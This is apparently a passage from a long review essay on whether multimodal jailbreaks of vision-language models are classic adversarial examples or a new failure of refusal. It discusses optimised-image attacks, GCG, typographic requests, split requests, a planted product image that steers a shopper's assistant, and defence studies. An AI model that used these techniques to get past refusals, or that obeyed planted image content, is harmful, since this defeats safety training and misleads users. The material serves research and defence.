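Attacks that move a picture's encoding also closely resemble attacks on classifiers. CLIP can label a picture by choosing the caption whose encoding is closest to the picture's, so moving the picture's encoding towards something else can make CLIP choose a wrong label. Peláez-González and colleagues describe two versions of this objective. One pushes the encoding away from that of the original picture, like a classifier attack that aims for any wrong label. The other pulls it towards an unrelated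 text, like an attack that aims for a specific wrong label. Neither version uses the language model to search for the altered picture.

Jain and colleagues mention that an attacker who wants any harmful output, and so has no single target, may use the score of a separate harmful-content classifier. In most of the white-box attacks on vision-language models that Liu, Cui and colleagues review, the attacker aims for a chosen text instead.

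Whichever objective the attacker picks, the search can proceed as it does against a classifier, with only the loss changed. Peláez-González and colleagues report that white-box jailbreaks of vision-language models often rely on attacks that already existed for classifiers and object detectors, among them projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method. But they don't attribute every jailbreak to sensitivity to small changes, which is one of three weaknesses in their taxonomy. They put a forbidden request drawn into a picture under another, the gaps in what safety training covered.

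Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, only partly support this view. They write the classical objective, with its budget ε, for multimodal models, but define jailbreaks separately and without a formula. Their examples do not fit this separation cleanly. They list one optimised attack under adversarial attacks but note that it also works as a jailbreak. They put the work of Carlini and colleagues under jailbreaks and describe it as a manipulation of attention mechanisms, whereas Carlini and colleagues say they followed the standard method for attacking image models.

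### Weaknesses that come with the encoder

Jain and colleagues give a reason to think that when the same search works on two kinds of model, it is often exploiting the same weakness in both. Developers usually reuse an existing encoder, so the new model inherits any sensitivity the encoder has to small changes. When an attacker alters a picture slightly, its encoding can shift a great deal, and the rest of the model works from the shifted encoding. Safety training of the language model does not repair this, so the weakness can persist in a model that reliably refuses forbidden text requests.

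If multimodal jailbreaks are adversarial examples in a new setting, an attacker with access only to the image encoder should have some success. *Jailbreak in Pieces* provides the clearest support. Jain and colleagues report that it steered models towards harmful answers using images computed without access to the language model. Dong and colleagues also misled Google's Bard with images computed against public encoders, which is further support.

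However, an error in the encoding does not always affect the answer. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Cui and colleagues attacked multimodal models on several tasks. The attacks made the models much worse at classifying and captioning pictures, but only slightly worse at answering questions about them. The encoder had the same weakness in each task, so the effect must also depend on how the task requires the language model to use the encoding.

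Jain and colleagues make only limited use of the argument for jailbreaks. In a table linking 11 jailbreak studies to underlying weaknesses, they list visual input processing for two. They more often list failures in how a model combines its inputs, a kind of weakness they call unique to multimodal models. They hold the continuity view about encoders, but their view of the rest of the model is closer to the novelty view.

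The argument also doesn't explain every jailbreak. Small changes to a picture can damage its encoding and cause a model to misread it, but the encoder's sensitivity to these changes doesn't explain why a model can read a picture correctly and still fail to refuse.

### What Carlini and colleagues tested

Carlini and colleagues first tested attacks on text, and the results seemed encouraging for safety training. They tested GPT-2, an older model without chat or safety training; a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to refuse; and Vicuna, a relative of LLaMA that they describe as fine-tuned to prevent toxic output. In each test, the attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message in an ordinary conversation to try to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens.

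The attacks used two existing methods for optimising text, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA, the stronger one, succeeded against GPT-2 in 67 percent of cases when the added tokens came before the user's question and in 84 percent when they came after it. Against Vicuna, ARCA succeeded in 6 and 8 percent of cases respectively, and GBDA in no more than 1 percent.

Safety training may not be the only reason for the low attack success rates against Vicuna. LLaMA had no safety training, yet ARCA succeeded against it in only 2 percent of cases when the added tokens came before the question, compared with 61 percent when they came after it. At least some of the failures therefore came from the difficulty of controlling a model's answer with tokens that are farther away from it.

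Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attacks, ARCA and GBDA, were too weak to tell a robust model from a fragile one. They first used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a token with a probability of about one in a million, which gave them a set of problems known to have solutions. ARCA solved 11 percent of these problems and GBDA solved 3 percent. With ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA still solved only 31 percent. Because the attacks failed on most problems known to have solutions, their low success rates against Vicuna are weak evidence that it is robust.

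The image attack was much simpler. OpenAI and Google had not yet released their multimodal models to the public, so Carlini and colleagues attacked LLaVA, two versions of the similar MiniGPT-4, and LLaMA Adapter, which feeds visual information into the language model differently. They started with an image of random noise and used projected gradient descent to make the model more likely to begin its reply with toxic text. The attack succeeded every time on all four models.

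The changes were small, too. Carlini and colleagues measured them as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The average was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the others. In a picture with 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.86 would be a typical change of about half a brightness level per value. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models, although these averages differ by a factor of only three to five.

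The contrast between text and image attacks is especially informative for MiniGPT-4, because its developers left Vicuna's weights unchanged when they added the visual part. A language model of the kind that had mostly withstood the text attacks failed completely when attacked through images. A second version, further trained on human preferences, needed image changes of about the same size (2.71 on average, against 2.51 for the first), and the variation within each version was far larger than that difference.

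This does not prove that the weakness is in the encoder. The gradient ran from the pixels to the output, and the search could exploit a weakness anywhere on that path. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 also differ in their encoders, connecting layers and language model training, so these results don't show which difference made LLaVA easier to attack. Carlini and colleagues leave this question for future work.

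The measure of success was also lenient. An answer counted if the toxic phrase appeared anywhere in it, and in a few of the text tests Vicuna followed the phrase with a retraction or disapproval. The 100 percent success rate therefore shows that an attacker could make the model produce particular words, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could get long, useful answers to forbidden questions.

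### The conjecture about text

The image attack had shown that some vectors make the language model produce harmful text, and the test with guaranteed solutions had shown that text attacks of the time failed to find inputs that work. Carlini and colleagues conjectured from these results that a better method of optimising text could make safety-trained models misbehave without any image.

A month later, Zou and colleagues presented the better method, GCG, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG is an optimised text attack that got safety-trained models to answer forbidden requests. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues later tested it on a different model in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) and measured a success rate of 64 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the same requests without an attack. This result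 is enough to confirm the conjecture, but the gap between 8 and 64 percent does not measure how much the method improved, because the model, the requests and the judge all differ from those in the ARCA tests.

GCG showed that optimised text can defeat safety training, so the failures of earlier text attacks were no longer good evidence that safety training resists them. Images had been the easier way to attack models, and for a few weeks had looked like the only way. GCG's success supports the continuity view, because a weakness that appears in both text and images when the search is good enough looks like a general property of neural networks. An account that attributes multimodal jailbreaks entirely to fragile image encoders also has to explain why text attacks succeed without one.

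Liu, Cui and colleagues trace multimodal jailbreaks to research on language models and give GCG as one example. But the GCG paper cites the papers by Goodfellow and colleagues and by Mądry and colleagues, along with the 2016 paper on transfer by Papernot and colleagues. GCG therefore connects the language-model research in their account directly to earlier work on image classifiers.

### Pixels and tokens

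The usual explanation for why images were so much easier to attack than text is that text is discrete, so an attacker cannot follow the gradient in tiny steps as with pixels. The nearest token in the right direction may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts the effect of switching to it, so the attacker has to test substitutions directly.

Digital images are, strictly speaking, as discrete as text, since each pixel value has only 256 levels. Carlini and colleagues call pixels "(near) continuous" for this reason. But neighbouring brightness levels have nearly the same effect on the model, so an attacker can make many small changes whose effects add up predictably (the linear explanation describes an extreme case of this). Text lacks this property, because two tokens with neighbouring numbers in the vocabulary may have nothing in common. The number of possible inputs doesn't explain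 why text is harder to attack, since twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10⁹⁰ texts, and there are vastly more possible images the size of an ordinary photograph.

The text attacks that Peláez-González and colleagues collect fit this account. Seven of the 18 attacks in their table on robustness assume white-box access, so the attacker could compute gradients, but only three use gradients to guide the search. The other four use methods such as genetic algorithms, which don't need small steps.

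The formulas in this account are also harder to apply to text than to images. Jain and colleagues set a separate perturbation budget for each kind of input, including text, and Jiang and colleagues limit the distance between the original prompt and the altered one. This distance has an obvious meaning for images, but for text someone must first define how to measure the difference between two sentences.

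A weakness of Carlini's comparison between text and image attacks was that the two differed in more than continuity. The text attacker controlled 30 tokens, whereas the image attacker controlled an entire picture, and this extra freedom might explain part of the difference in results.

Rando and colleagues partly tested whether images are easy to attack because they are continuous. They studied Chameleon, a family of models from Meta that turns pictures into tokens. Its tokeniser encodes a picture as 1,024 vectors and replaces each with an entry from a fixed list. This replacement makes the image a discrete input, like text, and interrupts the gradient. If continuity makes images easy to attack, this step should remove much of the advantage they give an attacker.

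Rando and colleagues had to replace the tokeniser with a continuous substitute to get gradients. They built two versions, and images optimised with them succeeded on 70 and 71 percent of requests, compared with 64 percent for GCG. They estimated that optimising the images took a little over a third of the computation GCG needed. When they restored the real tokeniser, the same images succeeded on 0 percent of requests for one version and 47.5 percent for the other.

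Image attacks therefore did better than text attacks while the path was continuous and worse once the tokeniser was back, as the explanation predicts. But the attacker controlled 1,024 image tokens and only 20 text tokens, so images may again have beaten GCG partly because they gave the attacker more tokens to work with. Rando and colleagues also computed the images for the stand-ins, so the drop in success with the real tokeniser partly reflects how badly each stand-in imitates it, and might be smaller with a better stand-in.

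A rough substitute for the blocked gradient was enough to find images that still worked after passing through the real tokeniser 47.5 percent of the time, which suggests that discrete inputs are not always safe from gradient-based attacks. Rando and colleagues took the idea from 2018 work by Athalye and colleagues on image classifiers with a similar interruption. The test limits the advantage of continuous input, but the attackers got around that limit with a method from earlier research on adversarial examples.

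### A long answer from a short target

Jailbreaks seem to fall well outside the classical problem of adversarial examples, in which an attack only has to make a classifier output one wrong label. An attacker who wants forbidden instructions needs an answer that stays on the subject for many sentences, and no attack can specify all of them in advance because the attacker doesn't know the answer yet.

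Carlini and colleagues reply that the attacker has to control only the beginning of the answer. In their experiments, a model that had begun its answer with harmful text continued producing it without further help. Peláez-González and colleagues report the same pattern in text-only models and hypothesize that safety training may mainly change the first few tokens of an answer. If a model has learned to refuse at the start but has learned little about stopping halfway, the attacker needs to force only a short opening. The attack then amounts to a few classifications in a row, which the older method can handle.

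But the choice of opening matters a lot. With the continuous stand-ins, Rando and colleagues saw success rates between 14 and 71 percent, depending on which opening they optimized the images to produce. An attacker who wants a classifier to answer "ostrich" doesn't face this choice, because that answer is the goal. In a jailbreak, the opening is a proxy for the goal, and some openings are better proxies than others.

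A jailbroken model's answers may also be of little use. When Carlini and colleagues asked an attacked model how to get away with a serious crime, it answered, but they judged its advice rather poor and thought a more capable model would do more harm. The optimisation removed the model's refusal but could not supply knowledge it lacked.

The reply works, but it somewhat weakens the continuity view. It relies on language models' tendency to continue what they have begun, which safety training does little to interrupt and which no image classifier shares. The older research explains how an attacker gets the model to produce the opening of a response, and this tendency explains why the opening is enough.

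### An attacker with nothing to hide

In the classical definition, the budget ε keeps an alteration too small to notice. Whether a jailbreak needs this limit depends on who the attacker is. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two cases. In one, a malicious user attacks the model directly and doesn't need stealth, because no one else sees the picture. In the other, an honest user gives the model material prepared by a third party, who may have to keep the alteration inconspicuous.

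Carlini and colleagues set ε, the limit on changes to the image, so high that it effectively did not constrain the search. They wrote that there was no inherent reason to keep the changes small and reported their sizes only to show how easy the attack was. Rando and colleagues dropped the limit and accepted images that no longer resembled anything. The basic algorithm in Peláez-González and colleagues' paper also has no such limit and instead uses ε for the loss at which the search may stop.

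In research on classifiers, the perturbation budget ε keeps changes to an image hard to notice, and it also ensures that the correct label stays the same. If no pixel in a photograph of a bus changes by more than one brightness level, the photograph still shows a bus, and any other label is an error. With an unlimited budget, an attacker could paint an ostrich over the bus, and "ostrich" would be the correct label. A jailbreak doesn't need this guarantee when the forbidden request is in the text, because the model should refuse that request whatever the image shows, even if it is pure static.

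Neither reason for the limit applies when the user is malicious, so proponents of the continuity view can drop it and still define what counts as an error. The limit does matter when the attacker is a third party. Shayegani and colleagues describe a seller who plants adversarial material in the text or pictures of a product page so that a shopper's AI assistant recommends the product. The shopper can also see the page, and a picture of coloured static would look odd.

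Dropping the limit ε makes the definition much wider. A white page with a forbidden request in black letters becomes as valid a solution as an image full of computed noise. Calling both adversarial examples is then true by definition, but it doesn't explain why they work. The continuity view has to rest on the shared search method and the inherited weaknesses of encoders. A typographic attack needs neither, since it requires no gradient and succeeds only if the model reads the words correctly.

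## The case that multimodal jailbreaks are a new kind of failure

The older attacks worked by making a classifier mistake one thing for another, so an attack that depends on accurate reading is hard to class as their descendant. Supporters of the novelty view trace multimodal jailbreaks to language models instead, as Liu, Cui and colleagues do in their history. Chen and colleagues likewise say that attackers first jailbroke language models and that similar patterns then spread to vision-language models. According to *JailbreakZoo* (2024), vision-language models have security problems similar to those of language models but face more varied attacks, because the attacker can use the picture, the text or both.

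Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, fault Zhang and colleagues' survey of ten years of attacks on vision tasks for failing to address the "unique multimodal security challenges" of vision-language models. They also say that jailbreaks often need no adversarial perturbation, because they exploit flaws in safety training or in how a model handles prompts.

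A table in Ye and colleagues' survey lists 28 attacks on finished models and marks 17 of them as jailbreaks. Eleven of the 17 use images optimised against the target model or a surrogate. The other six use only prompts, including typographic ones, and all six are black-box. Anyone who argues that multimodal jailbreaks are a new kind of failure therefore has to account for optimised images as well as prompt-based attacks.

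### Requests that the model reads and answers

Suppose a model refuses a typed request but answers when the same request is sent as a photo of a handwritten note. It must have read the note to answer it, so the failure was in refusal, not recognition. The usual explanation is that developers do safety training mostly with text. The model has learned to refuse certain typed requests, but the visual tokens of a handwritten request are different vectors that the training never covered.

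Ye and colleagues add a second cause. When developers teach a language model to handle pictures, they train it further on examples that contain no refusals, which can undo some of its safety training. Ye and colleagues report that this effect grows with the share of the model's weights that developers retrain.

These two causes should have different effects. A model that has forgotten its safety training should also refuse fewer text-only requests, whereas a model whose safety training never covered pictures should fail only when there is a picture. Forgetting cannot explain the jailbreaks of MiniGPT-4, because its developers left the language model's weights unchanged.

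Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *MM-SafetyBench*, an early and widely used test of the gap. They collected 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, from illegal activity to financial advice, and made three images for each, giving 5,040 question-image pairs. One image is a generated picture of the question's subject, one shows the question's key phrase in plain letters, and one combines the two. The typed question refers to the image instead of naming the subject. As a baseline, they also asked the original questions without an image.

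Their paper gives attack success rates for each scenario. The table below averages these rates, in percent, for the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, a successor to LLaVA. It separates two groups of scenarios that Liu, Zhu and colleagues judged by different criteria.

| Scenarios | Text only | Generated picture | Written phrase | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 41 | 45 | 72 | 72 |
| Eight with plainly harmful requests | 11 | 16 | 55 | 56 |
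| Five on politics, government, law, finance and health | 88 | 92 | 98 | 99 |

The overall averages understate the effect. In the five scenarios in the last row, an answer counted as unsafe if the model gave a political opinion or offered professional advice without a disclaimer and a warning. LLaVA-1.5 gave such answers nearly every time even without an image, so an attack could barely raise the rate. In the eight plainly harmful scenarios, the model answered about one in nine typed requests, but more than half when the key phrase was in the image.

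The low rate for typed requests suggests that LLaVA-1.5 kept much of its safety training, although a proper test of forgetting would compare LLaVA-1.5 with its language model before visual training.

A generated picture of the subject raised the rate by only five points, compared with 44 for the written phrase. The model may not have recognized what the picture was meant to show, since many of the subjects are hard to draw.

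Liu, Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested 12 models. Some looked safe because they misread the letters, described the picture instead of answering, or could not follow the question. The researchers therefore also counted how often each model refused. IDEFICS, an open model, had a low attack success rate mainly because its answers were irrelevant, while LLaVA-1.5 understood the questions and seldom refused.

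Perhaps the best argument that multimodal jailbreaks are a new kind of failure is that better recognition exposes a vision-language model to typographic jailbreaks, whereas it should protect a classifier from being fooled. A model has to read the instructions in an image before it can follow them. As models get better at reading, these attacks should therefore become more effective unless refusal improves too.

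Liu, Zhu and colleagues also placed a short instruction before each question, telling the model to refuse anything harmful. On a sample of 168 questions, the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5 fell from 77 to 16 percent. The encoder and pictures had not changed, so the model could apparently recognise most of the requests as harmful when prompted to check. Part of the drop may have another explanation, since such an instruction can make a model more cautious about everything. The instruction also helped less with models that were worse at following instructions.

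All of these models date from 2023, but the gap has not closed since. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, from 2026, tested six leading models. It reports that one picture-based attack succeeded 41 percent of the time against a model that refused 89 percent of the matching text requests, a gap of at least 30 points. However, this case was chosen because it was striking.

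### What a picture changes inside the model

MM-SafetyBench moves the key phrase into a picture and also rewords the typed question. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that either change could cause the jailbreak, and that a picture alone can hardly convey an abstract subject such as fraud. They therefore focused on cases where the whole harmful request stays in the typed text and an image accompanies it.

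If the only problem were that safety training had not covered requests in pictures, the image should make no difference here. Yet Wei and colleagues report that a blank image was enough to raise the success rate against LLaVA-1.5 by 28 percent on HADES, a set of harmful requests with images. (They probably mean percentage points, as they do elsewhere in the paper.)

Their main results also suggest that concealment matters less than the simple version of the argument implies. They tested three models on two datasets, with the request either typed in full or partly moved into the picture. In five of the six comparisons, the attack succeeded more often when the request was typed in full. For LLaVA-1.5 on questions from MM-SafetyBench, the success rate was 81 percent with the request typed in full and 67 percent with part of it in the picture. The exception was InternVL-Chat, a 19-billion-parameter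 model, on HADES, where the rate was 32 percent for the typed request and 68 percent for the partly concealed one.

It seems that safety training covers requests in pictures poorly, and that a picture can also weaken a model's refusal of requests that the training covers well.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues suggested an explanation for the second effect: a picture related to the request activates the connecting layer, which developers train without safety examples, while the language model's own safety training otherwise dominates. In a preliminary test, they paired typed requests with photographs. LLaVA-1.5 usually refused when the photograph was unrelated to the request, with attacks succeeding 5.1 percent of the time for illegal activity, but it answered far more often when the photograph was related. The blank image counts against their explanation, because it is unrelated to any request. Different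 requests and judges may account for some of the disagreement. The two teams agree that related pictures work better. When Wei and colleagues ranked five generated pictures for each request by how well they matched it, the success rate rose with the match.

To find out what the picture does, Wei and colleagues recorded the vector the model computes at the last token of the input, just before it begins to answer. They sorted these vectors into three groups: harmless inputs, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. In the middle and later layers, a linear classifier separated the three groups almost perfectly. The jailbroken answers often contained warnings about danger or illegality. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse.

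Guo and colleagues (2024) and Zou and colleagues (2025) argued instead that adding an image stops the model from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Wei and colleagues object that the earlier evidence came from requests partly hidden in pictures, where the harm may have been unclear to begin with.

The separation between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because harmful and harmless prompts also differ in subject and wording, and a classifier may pick up on those differences. Warnings can also be a stylistic pattern that the model produces for certain topics without assessing the request.

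Wei and colleagues have better evidence from intervening in the model. They first defined a jailbreak direction d, which points from the average vector of the refused requests to the average vector of the answered ones and has length 1. For any input, they then measured how far the image moves the model in that direction:

s = (h(image, text) − h(text)) · d

Here h is the vector at the last token, with or without the image. If s is large, the image has moved h towards the region where the model answers harmful requests. Dividing s by the length of the whole shift gives a cosine, which was usually above 0.3 for jailbroken inputs and below 0.1 for harmless ones.

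A cosine of 0.3 means that the jailbreak direction accounts for only 9 percent (0.3 squared) of the squared length of the shift. The rest carries other information, such as what the picture shows. When Wei and colleagues removed only the part along d, the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5 on HADES fell from 85 to 12 percent for pictures that combined an image with written words. Scores on two of three ordinary benchmarks did not change, and the third fell by half a point. In the opposite test, pushing the vectors of refused requests along d turned between 68 and 80 percent of the refusals into jailbreaks.

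These tests support the claim that refusal can fail separately from recognition. The support is weaker when part of the request is in the picture. After removing the direction, HADES attacks still succeeded 35 percent of the time on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 9 and 4 percent on the other two models. The three models in the main experiments have at most 19 billion parameters, so the mechanism might differ in the largest commercial systems.

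One result bears on the dispute with the continuity view. Wei and colleagues computed d from images made without optimisation, but removing d also reduced the success rate of an attack that uses an optimised image from 76 to 11 percent. Optimised images may therefore be another way to cause the same failure of refusal. The evidence is uncertain because the attack, as Ye and colleagues describe it, combines the optimised image with a generated picture and written text, which could account for much of the drop. If the result holds for optimised images alone, the older research would explain how attackers find such images, and the novelty view would explain why the model answers.

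### Harmless parts that are harmful together

A second argument for treating multimodal jailbreaks as new is that no one could recognise some requests as harmful from the text or the picture alone. For example, a user might send a photograph of a golf club in a crowded kitchen and ask, "How hard can I swing this?" A good answer has to take account of the people in the picture, but a model that checks the text and the image separately will find nothing wrong with either.

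Safety training is difficult here because questions and pictures can be combined in so many ways. A thousand questions and a thousand pictures are only 2,000 items to check separately, but they form a million pairs. Developers cannot train the model on every harmful pair, so it has to infer what a new combination means.

Liu, Cui and colleagues write that several kinds of input create complex interactions for attackers to exploit. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built this idea into a benchmark, *MME-Safety*, and tested 17 models on it. They rate how well each kind of input conceals the harm separately from how severe the harm is, and argue that combined inputs easily bypass safeguards designed for one kind. Other benchmarks focus entirely on this problem, including *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* and *Multimodal Situational Safety*, both cited in *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday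 conversations with pictures.

These benchmarks can mix two situations. In the first, an attacker splits a forbidden request between text and picture. MM-SafetyBench does this, since neither a question about "this product" nor a picture of a noun amounts to a request on its own. In the second, the user is hiding nothing and may not have noticed the danger. This is a safety failure but hardly a jailbreak, because the user is not trying to get past a refusal and the model may never have learned to refuse such a pairing of text and picture.

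*Jailbreak in Pieces* seems to be a split request, but the picture is harmless only to a human viewer. Ye and colleagues explain that the text is a generic instruction and that the attacker optimises the picture until the encoder represents it much like something dangerous. A check of the picture's encoding might therefore find the harm without the text. The attack uses the old method, optimising an input, to produce one half of a combination, so each view explains part of it.

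Attackers can also split a request without using pictures, as in two attacks on text-only models that Chen and colleagues describe. Kang and colleagues divided forbidden content into pieces that no filter would flag and relied on the language model to combine them. Li and colleagues, in DrAttack, broke a request into smaller, harmless prompts and had the model reconstruct the original meaning from examples.

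The same is true of the gap in safety training. In Chen and colleagues' survey, attackers also get past refusals by translating a request into another language or rewriting it as computer code. Chen and colleagues write that the code attack works because the input is too unlike the examples used in safety training, which is also how others explain attacks through pictures. On this explanation, a picture is one more format that the model can read but safety training has not covered.

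Both arguments describe failures that have no close counterpart in image classifiers, which have no requests to refuse and no second input to combine with the first. But both failures existed in text-only language models before anyone attached an image encoder, so the case that they are new is stronger as a claim about language models than as a claim about images. The blank image's effect is the best candidate for something that images add, because the request itself stays in ordinary text.

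### A label on an apple and a request on a page

Typographic attacks are a good test of whether multimodal jailbreaks are a new kind of failure, because the attacks came first. In March 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) reported that written words could mislead CLIP. According to the paper's contribution notes, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read. After the team found that it used text to classify images, he proposed attacks with written words. Chelsea Voss then confirmed that the attacks worked and found examples in ordinary photographs.

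In the best-known example, researchers put a label with the word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod. *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (holo.mg, 2021) quotes their account of the result.

The cause lies in how CLIP represents words and images. Goh and colleagues found single units in the network that respond to a concept in more than one form. One, for example, responds to both pictures of Spider-Man and the word "spider". If a written word and the thing it names produce similar activity, a label can compete with the object it is stuck to.

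The weakness persists in newer models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 percent on average. It also describes research tracing the effect to particular attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's encoder, which pass information about written words into the summary of the whole image. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that adjusting such components, without retraining, made CLIP's classifications more robust. The same adjustment helped several current vision-language models answer questions about pictures that contained distracting text.

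In all of these cases, the model makes a recognition error. A request written in a picture is different, although researchers often use the same name for both. *Dyslexify* (2025), which presents a defence for CLIP, lists both wrong labels and bypassed safety filters as effects of typographic attacks. Ye and colleagues put both under "malicious typography", with two examples. The first, by Qraitem and colleagues, adds words that resemble the objects in a picture to confuse the model's classification, and the second is FigStep. However, the table by Ye and colleagues marks only FigStep as a jailbreak.

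| | Misleading label | Request in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| What the words do | Name something that is not there | Ask for something forbidden |
| Correct response | Identify the real object | Read the words and refuse |
| What fails | Recognition | Refusal |
| Effect of ignoring written words | Removes the error | Stops the attack, but also ordinary reading |
| Possible without safety training | Yes | No |

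The fourth row suggests a practical way to distinguish the two attacks. An encoder that ignored writing would call the labelled apple an apple. It would also block a request written in a picture, but only because the model could no longer read, which would make it useless for street signs or receipts. A proper remedy for the second attack has to preserve the model's ability to read and change how it responds to what it reads. Better accuracy on mislabelled objects is therefore not evidence that a model will refuse written requests.

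Goh and colleagues' work is a precedent for only part of what typographic jailbreaks do. They showed that CLIP reads text in images and that anyone with a pen can exploit this, without gradients or invisible changes. Attacks with visible text are therefore at least two years older than typographic jailbreaks. But CLIP had no refusals to get past, so it could not be jailbroken in the present sense, and the apple example has no bearing on the claim that a written request can defeat safety training.

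### Narrow and broad definitions

Whether a typographic jailbreak counts as an adversarial example depends on the definition, which researchers disagreed about before vision-language models existed. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) noted that much of the field used the narrow, classical definition, which requires a restricted change to an input that the model handles correctly. They preferred a broader definition, from earlier work by their co-author Goodfellow, that covers any input designed to make a model err. The later definition by Carlini and colleagues also covers any such input.

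More than fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker must stay within a perturbation budget, a limit on how much the input can be changed, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real-world example of an attacker who needed the change to be undetectable. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

They proposed to classify attackers by what limits them in practice. The last column of the table extends their scheme to multimodal models.

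| Limit on the attacker | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Multimodal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may notice the change | None that convinced them | An optimised image within a tight budget |
| The original content must survive | A pirated broadcast that evades a copyright filter | A visibly altered product photograph |
| The input must not look suspicious | A disguise that passes security guards | A planted image that an honest user will also see |
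| The input must carry certain content | Spam | A request written in a picture |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone | Computed static from a malicious user |

Image spam, in the fourth row, resembles typographic jailbreaks and does not involve gradients. Spammers put advertisements into image attachments designed to get past automatic filters. They made each image from scratch, so there was no original photograph from which to measure a distance. Gilmer and colleagues add that research on small perturbations developed largely apart from this older work on spam and malware.

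Under the narrow definition, typographic jailbreaks are not adversarial examples, which supports the view that they are a new kind of failure. But the definition also excludes the images that Carlini and colleagues computed without an effective limit on the size of the change, and those images are among the best evidence for continuity. Because the definition depends on the size of the change, it puts an optimised jailbreak and a written one in different categories even if both defeat refusal in the same way.

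The broad definition covers nearly everything, including a typed message that persuades a chatbot not to refuse, so supporters of the novelty view can accept it without weakening their case much. It does keep the older research's questions about what the attacker wants, what the attacker can change and who else will see the input.

Even the framework of Gilmer and colleagues may not cover every jailbreak. They assume that an attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error, and they warn that the framework may be missing something important about the system if the attacker can reach the same goal more easily without one. Spam meets this assumption, because the filter labels an advertisement as legitimate mail. Whether a jailbreak does depends on what counts as the label. If a language model in effect sorts requests into those to answer and those to refuse, every jailbreak is a labelling error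 and the framework applies.

If Wei and colleagues are right, the model has already represented the request as harmful and answers anyway, so the error comes after the labelling, as in the kind of case the warning describes. This gives the novelty view a more precise claim than the observation that typographic attacks use large letters. The claim is also testable, because it would be false if better experiments showed that a picture stops the model from recognising harm.

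### Are jailbreaks a "structural hallucination"?

Chen and colleagues give a much broader reason for locating the problem in language models. They call jailbreaking a "structural hallucination", an unavoidable feature of large language models' output. In this field, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

They borrow an argument from another paper that better designs, larger datasets and added checks can never eliminate errors completely. The argument rests on five claims. No training data can contain every fact, so a model must sometimes reason from incomplete information. Even with complete data, it could not be certain of retrieving the right piece every time. Natural language is ambiguous, so the model may misunderstand what a user wants. Text generation runs into problems that no procedure can solve in general, such as determining whether a given program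 will ever stop (the halting problem). And no fact-checking process can remove every error in a finite number of steps.

Nearly all of this concerns whether an answer is true, whereas a jailbreak is a failure to refuse. A jailbroken answer does the most damage when it is accurate, because an attacker gains little from an invented procedure that does not work. Gaps in the training data make false answers more likely, but they also make a jailbreak less harmful if the missing facts are the dangerous ones.

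The conclusion does not follow, because a model that replies "I can't help with that" to every input has incomplete knowledge and cannot solve the halting problem, yet nobody can jailbreak it. Such a model would never hallucinate either, so the original argument must assume that the model has to give a substantive answer. That assumption is reasonable for factual questions, but the correct response to a forbidden request is to refuse. A proof that jailbreaks are unavoidable would have to show that no model that answers some requests usefully and refuses others can always decide correctly which to refuse.

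The step about ambiguity is relevant to that line. The same words and picture can be a harmful request from one person and a legitimate one from another, so a model that sees only the input will sometimes choose wrongly. This makes a perfect record implausible, but it does not show how many requests will get through or whether an attacker can get a chosen one answered. It also does not fit the failures in the tests by Wei and colleagues, where the typed requests were explicitly harmful and the models often added a warning to their answers.

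The passage also conflicts with the rest of the survey. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from jailbreaks by intent and trigger, and they list clarifying this difference as one of their contributions. The conflict seems to start at the opening of the argument, where they describe the jailbreak problem as generating "incorrect or inappropriate outputs". A proof about incorrect outputs then appears to cover inappropriate ones too.

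## Whether an attack made on one model works on another

Definitions and suspected causes have not settled whether multimodal jailbreaks are adversarial examples in a new setting, but researchers can look for evidence by measuring transfer. Adversarial examples made against one image classifier often fool others. If multimodal jailbreaks are similar, an image optimised against one vision-language model should often jailbreak others too. Attackers usually depend on such transfer when they use an optimised image on a commercial model.

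### What transferred between image classifiers

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial handwritten digits transferred between networks trained on different data, but how often depended heavily on the size of the change. They split 60,000 digits into two halves, trained networks on each half and tested adversarial digits made for one half's networks on the other's. When the changes were about 6 percent of the pixel range, only 5 to 8 percent of the digits caused errors, compared with 2 to 3 percent for random noise of similar size. When the changes were enlarged to 10 percent, the rate rose to between 22 and 50 percent, while noise stayed below 3 percent.

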